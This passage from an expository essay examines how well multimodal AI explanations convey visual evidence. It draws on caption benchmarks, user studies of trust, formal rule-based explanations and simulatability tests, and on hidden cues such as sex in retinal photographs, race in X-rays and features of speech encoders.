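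The gaps reflect more than what the captions lost. Each model answered the questions itself when given the images, but Qwen answered them from the captions, so some of the difference may be due to Qwen's mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped select the questions. A question entered the benchmark automatically only if both answered it correctly from the image, and people reviewed the rest. This procedure partly explains GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with images.

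### Which details survive

Yang and colleagues report the gap by domain but not by type of question. For types of question, they give only the scores from captions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and an admission that the caption lacks the answer scores slightly more than guessing would, or 0.30 with four options. An empty caption would therefore still score about 30% on four-option questions. The table gives averages across models for photographs:

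| Type of question | Score | Caption lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Things a careless description might invent | 85.3% | 10.0% |
| The scene as a whole, such as the weather | 82.3% | 14.7% |
| Which objects are present | 77.7% | 4.3% |
| Actions and interactions | 76.9% | 22.4% |
| Attributes, such as color or material | 69.0% | 32.5% |
| Spatial relations | 62.8% | 30.6% |

Within these groups, scene type scored 88%, color and size about 75%, material 55%, orientation 52% and distance 45%. Because admitting ignorance earned credit, a score of 45% means the captions conveyed very little about distance. On product pages, brand names scored 85% and fine print 68%.

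A low score can mean that the model misjudged the detail, as with the cube and the gap, or left it out. For spatial relations and attributes, the caption lacked the answer nearly a third of the time, so omissions account for a large part of the low scores.

Those omissions are weak evidence about what language can express. One of the hardest questions was whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. The right answer was the single word "open", but none of the models' captions led the reader to it. The models had written their captions without being given the question.

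Lengthening captions from an average of 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35 points. Lack of space was therefore not the main obstacle, even though a caption can carry only so much information. Prompts that listed the kinds of detail to cover produced even longer captions, but scores fell in 23 of 25 categories compared with prompts that simply asked for a very long description. GPT-5, for example, filled in the list like a form.

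An explanation has an advantage over these captions because the model has seen the question. In *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), GPT-4o described pictures from exam papers with and without the accompanying question. When it had the question, its descriptions tended to be much shorter and to concentrate on what mattered for the answer. Tests that use captions written without the question may therefore underestimate how well an explanation could describe the relevant detail.

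### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

A person who cannot see the picture may use the explanation to decide whether to believe the answer. A study by He and colleagues examined this using the two scores mentioned earlier, Visual Fidelity (the share of an explanation's details that a second model confirms in the image) and Contrastiveness.

To calculate Contrastiveness, software first masks every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each of them:

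contrastiveness = P(text implies the chosen answer) / Σ P(text implies each possible answer)

In the example where a model wrongly said a photograph was taken at noon, the explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Visual Fidelity was 0.50.

Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows results for questions about everyday photographs. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses.

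| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| The product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Some confirmed and unconfirmed details | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

When people saw only the explanation, they accepted most of the wrong answers. Also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and cut false acceptance by 15.4 points. Much of that cut may have come from people becoming warier, because a random number presented as the AI's confidence cut false acceptance by 10 points. The random number barely changed accuracy and made people reject more correct answers, whereas the real score made them reject fewer. Accuracy is therefore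 a better measure of the score's benefit than false acceptance.

The last row is encouraging for explanations in words, because telling people which details a second model could and couldn't confirm worked almost as well as the best score. On questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, listing details in this way raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1%.

A supplementary study showed people the answer first, then the explanation, and then a score or description of the explanation's quality. Across seven groups judging the everyday photographs, people were unsure in 63 to 86% of cases when they saw only the answer, and in 17 to 38% after they read the explanation. When people did make a judgment, their accuracy hardly changed, averaging about 59% before the explanation and 60% after. The cases they had left undecided were probably harder, so the explanations may have given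 them some useful information. But the explanations reduced people's uncertainty far more than an accuracy of 60% justifies.

These participants judged whether the answer was correct, not what it was based on. A confirmed detail may have played no part in the answer.

### Explanations as rules and axioms

A more formal explanation might leave less room for vague wording. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The models saw one or five labeled pictures from each of two to four classes, such as flower species or dog breeds, then classified a new picture.

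They did this under five conditions. In the first, they gave only the label. In each of the other four, they also wrote one of a short explanation, a list of visual features, a set of IF–THEN rules, or axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories. For example, an axiom might state that anything with striped petals belongs to class A. The model would then state that the new flower has striped petals and derive its class.

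GPT-5-thinking-mini, which could see the new picture, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The table includes its scores for how specific the details were, how well they distinguished the chosen class from the others, and how logically the text hung together:

| Output | Accuracy, all models | Accuracy, Qwen3 VL 8B | Specific | Distinguishing | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | – | – | – |
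| Short explanation | 93.6% | 92.7% | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| IF–THEN rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Axioms | 90.1% | 83.0% | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Average accuracy fell with each step toward more formal explanations, but most of the drop came from Qwen writing axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude from the decline that explaining is harder than predicting alone. However, the other three models averaged 93.3% with labels only and 92.5% with axioms, and ordinary explanations barely lowered accuracy across the four models.

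The quality scores did not fall steadily either. IF–THEN rules produced the most specific and distinguishing details, so some structure seems to help. Axioms scored lowest on both, although the judge found few false claims in them (4.40 out of 5 for avoiding invention). The models could imitate the form of a logical definition but included little useful visual detail.

Between labels and axioms, the paper's own figures show that accuracy fell least for textures, by 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for flowers, 3.8 for common objects and 4.1 for pets. The paper nevertheless states that accuracy declined most for textures, which it describes as harder to put into formal words. Textures had the lowest accuracy throughout, including when the models didn't have to describe them.

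Explanations with more distinguishing details tended to accompany correct labels, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for the first three formats and 0.21 for axioms. But the judge saw both the picture and the chosen label, so it could often have recognized a wrong label and marked the explanation down for that reason. Some correct labels came with false explanations, as when a model identified a flower but gave the wrong number of petals. A detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog also may not be the one the model used to tell them apart.

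### Predicting the model instead of the picture

Several tests evaluate captions without using questions. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) uses the caption as a search query and measures how closely the retrieved images resemble the original. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) uses an image generator to recreate the picture from the caption, then checks whether the new picture can be used for the same tasks. The 300 words about the mug could pass both tests without revealing why the model called it repaired.

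Giving the reader the picture removes most of this advantage, because a description then adds little. *WeNLEX* (2026) does this for chest X-rays. A second model tries to reproduce a classifier's output from the X-ray alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The explanation's contribution is

gain = agreement with X-ray and explanation − agreement with X-ray alone

However, an explanation that merely names the diagnosis would also produce a gain.

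In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem can be, though only for text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a reader that always gave the true category would match it 50% of the time. Language models acting as readers matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, without seeing any explanations or examples of its behavior. These models must have made at least two-fifths of the classifier's errors too, probably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations usually changed little, though it helped more when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

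Researchers can replace the category names with labels like "Class 0" to stop readers from classifying the texts themselves. As one "explanation", Poché and colleagues then told the reader only that Class 0 was associated with "surgeon". This explanation beat every other one of its type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. It revealed what the label stood for, so the reader could again classify the texts on its own.

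In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model reads an explanation of another model's answer, then predicts that model's answer to an altered question. This makes it harder to succeed by repeating the original answer, because the alteration can change the answer. Fluent explanations were not reliably the most useful in this test.

For the mug, researchers could show a reader the photograph and the explanation, then a second photograph with the dull band edited out and the chip left in. A reader who knew that the band had decided the answer could predict that the model would no longer label the mug as repaired, but one who knew only that the mug had both features would have to guess.

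## Evidence that has no established name

A reader can learn about the dull band on the mug because English has words for it. Some image classifiers use evidence that experts could not describe, even after the classifiers' results had shown that it existed. Researchers have since described part of this evidence in ordinary words and measurements. The rest can be conveyed by pointing to part of the input, showing contrasting examples, giving numbers or coining a word, but each of these methods leaves something out.

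### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* described neural networks that estimate facts about patients from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The networks were trained on data from 284,335 patients. In tests on other patients, their age estimates were off by about 3.3 years on average, and they distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97. This means that they would give a higher "female" score to a randomly chosen woman's photograph than to a randomly chosen man's about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

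The AUC depends on the patients. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed clinical population. That is still far better than ophthalmologists can do unaided. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, and the ophthalmologists did no better than guessing or than 31 non-experts.

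The first attempts to find the cue mainly showed where it was. The 2018 study identifies the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. A 2024 review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes another network that relied on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. A doctor who knows that the optic disc matters still doesn't know whether to look at its size, shape or color.

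Delavari and colleagues used explainability tools to form hypotheses about what differs between male and female eyes, then tested them statistically. According to the team's conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, five of nine hypotheses held up on new photographs. In male eyes, the blood vessels are longer, have more nodes and branches, and cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc is also darker.

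The researchers then taught both groups to look for these differences. Accuracy rose to about 66%, according to *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a report from the team's research institute, VCHRI. Ipek Oruç, one of the researchers, infers that more differences remain to be discovered. That may be right, but the readers may also have misjudged the known differences, since the total length of a branching network of vessels is hard to estimate by eye.

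Ophthalmologists could already describe this part of the evidence with the common words "longer", "more branched" and "darker", but they did not know that these differences are associated with sex.

### Race in X-rays

Nobody has found such a simple description for a second case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social, political and legal construct. Radiologists generally believed that medical images do not reveal race. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

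The researchers tested several possible explanations by checking how well other information about the patients predicted race without the image:

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | up to 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the networks' performance on the images. The cue also has no clear location. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that had most influenced the network, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks even performed well on images filtered so heavily that people could see no anatomy in them.

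Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each X-ray to the percentage of pixels with each gray value. A classifier given only these percentages distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of up to 0.77. On average, Black patients' X-rays had fewer pixels in a range of light grays that corresponds to bone and some organs, and more in a range of dark grays. Body build may explain some of this difference. Networks that received whole images from a single model of scanner reached 0.99, so the gray values account for only part of the evidence.

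Differences in how hospitals take X-rays seem to be another part of the explanation. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as showing that recording parameters, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a great deal. These differences cannot be the whole explanation either, because Burns and colleagues saw no change in the results from whole images when they also held the X-ray tube's voltage and the exposure fixed, and Gichoya and colleagues' networks still worked when trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment. In August 2026, *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues) still described the exact mechanisms as unclear.

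A network that can learn to predict race from X-rays does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease, then used a probe to test how well the networks' vectors predicted race. The AUC was only 0.64, or 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the second figure to 0.59 but did not change the first, and it hardly affected diagnosis. So engineers can weaken a cue somewhat without being able to say what it is.

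These classifiers don't produce text, so they didn't fail to explain anything. People have no shared description of the evidence the classifiers used. A multimodal model that picked up the same evidence would also have difficulty describing it, because its training text cannot contain a description that nobody has written. The problem isn't limited to demographic facts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* recounts that networks have also used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel.

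### Automatic labels for audio features

People can also fail to learn what a model has detected because the program that labels its internal features chooses words that are too general. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, ran into this problem with two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each internal vector *x* as a combination of a few features from a long learned list:

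f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *f* gives the strength of each feature, σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and *x̂* is the reconstructed vector. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Aparin and colleagues used 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing that someone can name, such as laughter.

To name the features automatically, the researchers joined the moments when a feature was most active into two-second clips and gave the clips to an audio captioning model. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then combined the captions into one label. This method produced useful labels that were not in the datasets' annotations, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But it labeled a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The researchers also warn that the clips for a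 single vowel contain many people making the same isolated sound, which the captioning model may mistake for a conversation.

Much of the phonetic detail missing from the labels was present in the encoders' features. Aparin and colleagues used time-aligned transcripts to match features with phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). At least one active feature was matched to the correct phoneme in 92% of moments for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This is a generous test, because many features can be active at once.

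The researchers blame the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. The evidence in this case does have a name, since English speakers can write the syllable as "ba" and phonetics has a symbol for every vowel. A person who listened to the clips would probably recognize the syllable at once.

Even if a better captioning model labeled a feature accurately, the label would describe only a small part of what the audio model has stored about the sound, because that information is spread over many features. One or two features were enough to recognize a spoken vowel, but Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, about 19%, to erase the letter "A" almost completely from HuBERT's vectors. With a more constrained classifier, removing 160 to 400 was enough.

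### "That shade"

Philosophers have long debated whether people's concepts are as fine-grained as their perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many color concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Someone may see that two greens differ but have no concept that fits only one of them. Philosophers have used this observation to argue that perception represents some details without concepts.

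John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a person looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade". The phrase expresses a concept as fine-grained as the experience, because the sample supplies the detail. McDowell adds that the person must be able to recognize the shade again for at least a short time after the experience ends. Otherwise, the person would only be reacting to what is in view and would have no concept of the shade.

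Sean Kelly uses this requirement to argue against McDowell in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). People can often distinguish two similar shades side by side but cannot tell, a little later, which of the two they saw. If having a concept requires recognizing its instances, then people see shades for which they have no concept, not even the concept "that shade". A defender of McDowell can drop the requirement, but then has to explain what else makes "that shade" a concept.

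The debate is about human experience, but whichever side is right, it shows that an explanation using a phrase like "that shade" has two requirements. The reader needs the sample, because the phrase conveys nothing to someone who can't see it. The reader also has to recognize the feature in the next picture, or the explanation won't help predict what the model will do there. A model that gives the location of the dull band and writes "that finish" might meet the first requirement for someone holding the mug. It meets the second only if the reader remembers the finish well enough to recognize it again.

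### Pointing to part of the input

Pointing to part of an image works best when the reader can name what is there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that medical classifiers have relied on chest drains in X-rays and on surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin. A doctor who sees a box around a chest drain needs almost no further explanation, because they know what a drain is and can see why it would accompany disease.

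A box around the optic disc is much less informative to the same doctor, because it shows where to look but not what to look for. The evidence of race in an X-ray is spread throughout the image, so a correct box would contain nearly all of it and would not even show where to look.

Sound has the same limitation, because a marker on half a second of speech doesn't show whether the vowel, the pitch or the loudness mattered. Aparin and colleagues added some information by averaging the spectrograms around the moments when a feature was active. The average showed sound beginning for one HuBERT feature and ending for another, so the researchers could identify both as detectors of speech boundaries. Averaging works for a pattern that looks similar every time, but it would blur one that varies.

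*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether close-ups help an automatic system describe X-rays. The system receives two sets of images and describes how they differ. The full version also marks the regions that support each proposed difference and looks at enlarged views of them in the next round. With this step, the system's first answer was right for 47.4% of pairs, up from 45.6%. There were only 57 pairs of sets, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer and could easily be chance.

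### Contrasting examples

Two images that differ in only one feature can show that feature in a way that a box drawn on an image cannot. For example, if two photographs of a retina are identical except that the area around the optic disc is dark in one and light in the other, the reader can see what to look for without having a word for it.

Real photographs rarely differ in only one respect. Comparing large sets gets around this, because differences that have nothing to do with the classification tend to average out. Shen and colleagues' system does this in two steps. First, it takes 20 images from each set, writes captions for them, and has a language model propose differences. Then a second model, which scores how well an image matches a text, checks each proposal *c* against all the images:

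score(c) = average match with set A − average match with set B

The system's first answer is the proposal with the highest score. On pairs that radiologists rated hard, this answer was right only 23% of the time. Replacing the machine's captions with radiologists' reports raised accuracy across all pairs from 47% to 51%.

All 57 differences in this test already had names because the researchers used radiologists' reports to propose them and to sort the images. The results therefore don't show whether the method can find an unnamed difference. By design, it can report only differences that a language model can put into words and a second model can match to a text.

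This limits what the system can contribute on race. Shen and colleagues trained a network to predict race from chest X-rays, selected images it confidently classified as White or Asian, and had the system compare the two sets. For White patients, the system's proposed differences included the position of catheters and breathing tubes. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten differences emphasized normal findings. The researchers conclude that such networks rely largely on confounders like these instead of biology.

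The list shows what accompanied the network's predictions, but nobody tested whether removing the tubes from the images changed those predictions. Gichoya and colleagues' results suggest that tubes and diseases cannot be the main cue, because their networks did almost equally well on X-rays with no abnormal findings. A diffuse difference in brightness could have mattered more without appearing on the list.

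Generated images make it easier to isolate the effect of one attribute. Ma and colleagues trained an image generator to produce versions of a chest X-ray that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race, but are otherwise the same. They checked whether a diagnostic model's output changed between versions. On synthetic test images, this method flagged 96.1% of biased models, but it also wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones.

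Ma and colleagues used the images to test models, not to teach readers. A doctor could compare such a pair, but the generator may have changed several things at once, because it learned from ordinary data what goes with the attribute. The doctor may also notice the wrong change, or see no difference at all. Comparison by eye is not promising for an X-ray that keeps its clue to race after filtering has removed all visible anatomy.

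### Measurements

A measurement shows what differs and by how much, and another person can repeat it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 measurements of the retina, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue at nine places. Yamashita and colleagues included the fovea as one of these places because maps from neural networks had highlighted it.

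A formula combines the measurements into one number between 0 and 1, which the researchers call the fundus sex index:

index = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₄₂x₄₂))

The *x* values are the measurements, and the β values are weights that the researchers fitted to 1,653 healthy eyes from Kumejima, an island in Japan. A low index means a more typically male retina. The index identified sex correctly 80.4% of the time in people over 40. The team also used such measurements to find differences that anyone can understand. Women tend to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener color around the disc.

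Yamashita and colleagues compare the 80.4% with an accuracy of 97% for neural networks and suggest that their measurements may miss some of the evidence. But the 2018 figure is an AUC of 0.97, which does not mean that 97% of the answers were correct. The 2024 review reports a similar network with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source. The 42 measurements may therefore capture more of what networks use than the comparison suggests. To find out, researchers would have to test the measurements and the networks on the same eyes.

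Even equal accuracy would not show that a network relies on these measurements. To check, someone would have to edit, for example, the color around the optic disc and see whether the network's output changed.

Measurements are also harder for the reader to check than descriptions. A doctor can look for "greener around the disc" but not for an index of 0.64. Many different combinations of angles and colors could produce that number, and the reader has to trust the software that calculated it.

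### New words

People coin words when they need to refer to something often. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and models categorize the world differently, and that people will need new words to teach models human concepts and to learn the models' concepts. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be precise. "Fundus sex index" has some of these qualities, since this short term stands for 42 weighted measurements.

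Hewitt and colleagues first tried the idea on a language model's own output, teaching the model one new word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes them more varied. A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), extends the method to concepts such as flattery and wrong answers. The researchers add a word to the vocabulary and train only its vector on examples of the concept, so the rest of the model stays the same.

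The researchers then ask the model to explain the new word in ordinary language. To check the explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measure whether it has the same effect on the output. Some explanations that pass this test still mislead readers because they contain what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which are words that have the intended effect on the model but that people see as unrelated.

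These experiments use text and test whether a word works on a model. They don't test whether people can learn the word, which is the harder question when it names a detail in an image or a sound. A new name like "brick" for a squiggle or "an overwhelming quack" for a sound tells readers little until they learn what it stands for.

A new word therefore needs either a definition in terms of measurements or a set of examples from which readers can learn to recognize the feature. It resembles "that shade" in needing something to accompany it, but a reader who cannot pick out new instances has not learned the word. Once readers have learned it, an explanation can use it without showing the examples again.

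The retina experiment comes closest to a test with readers. In it, people learned to recognize features they had not known about and then applied them to new photographs. But the researchers scored them on identifying the patient's sex, not on predicting the network's output, including its mistakes. In a direct test, one group would learn a word for a feature from labeled examples, and another group would see the same examples without the word. Both groups would then use the network's explanations to predict its answers for new images. If the first group did better, the word itself would have helped, not just practice with the pictures.
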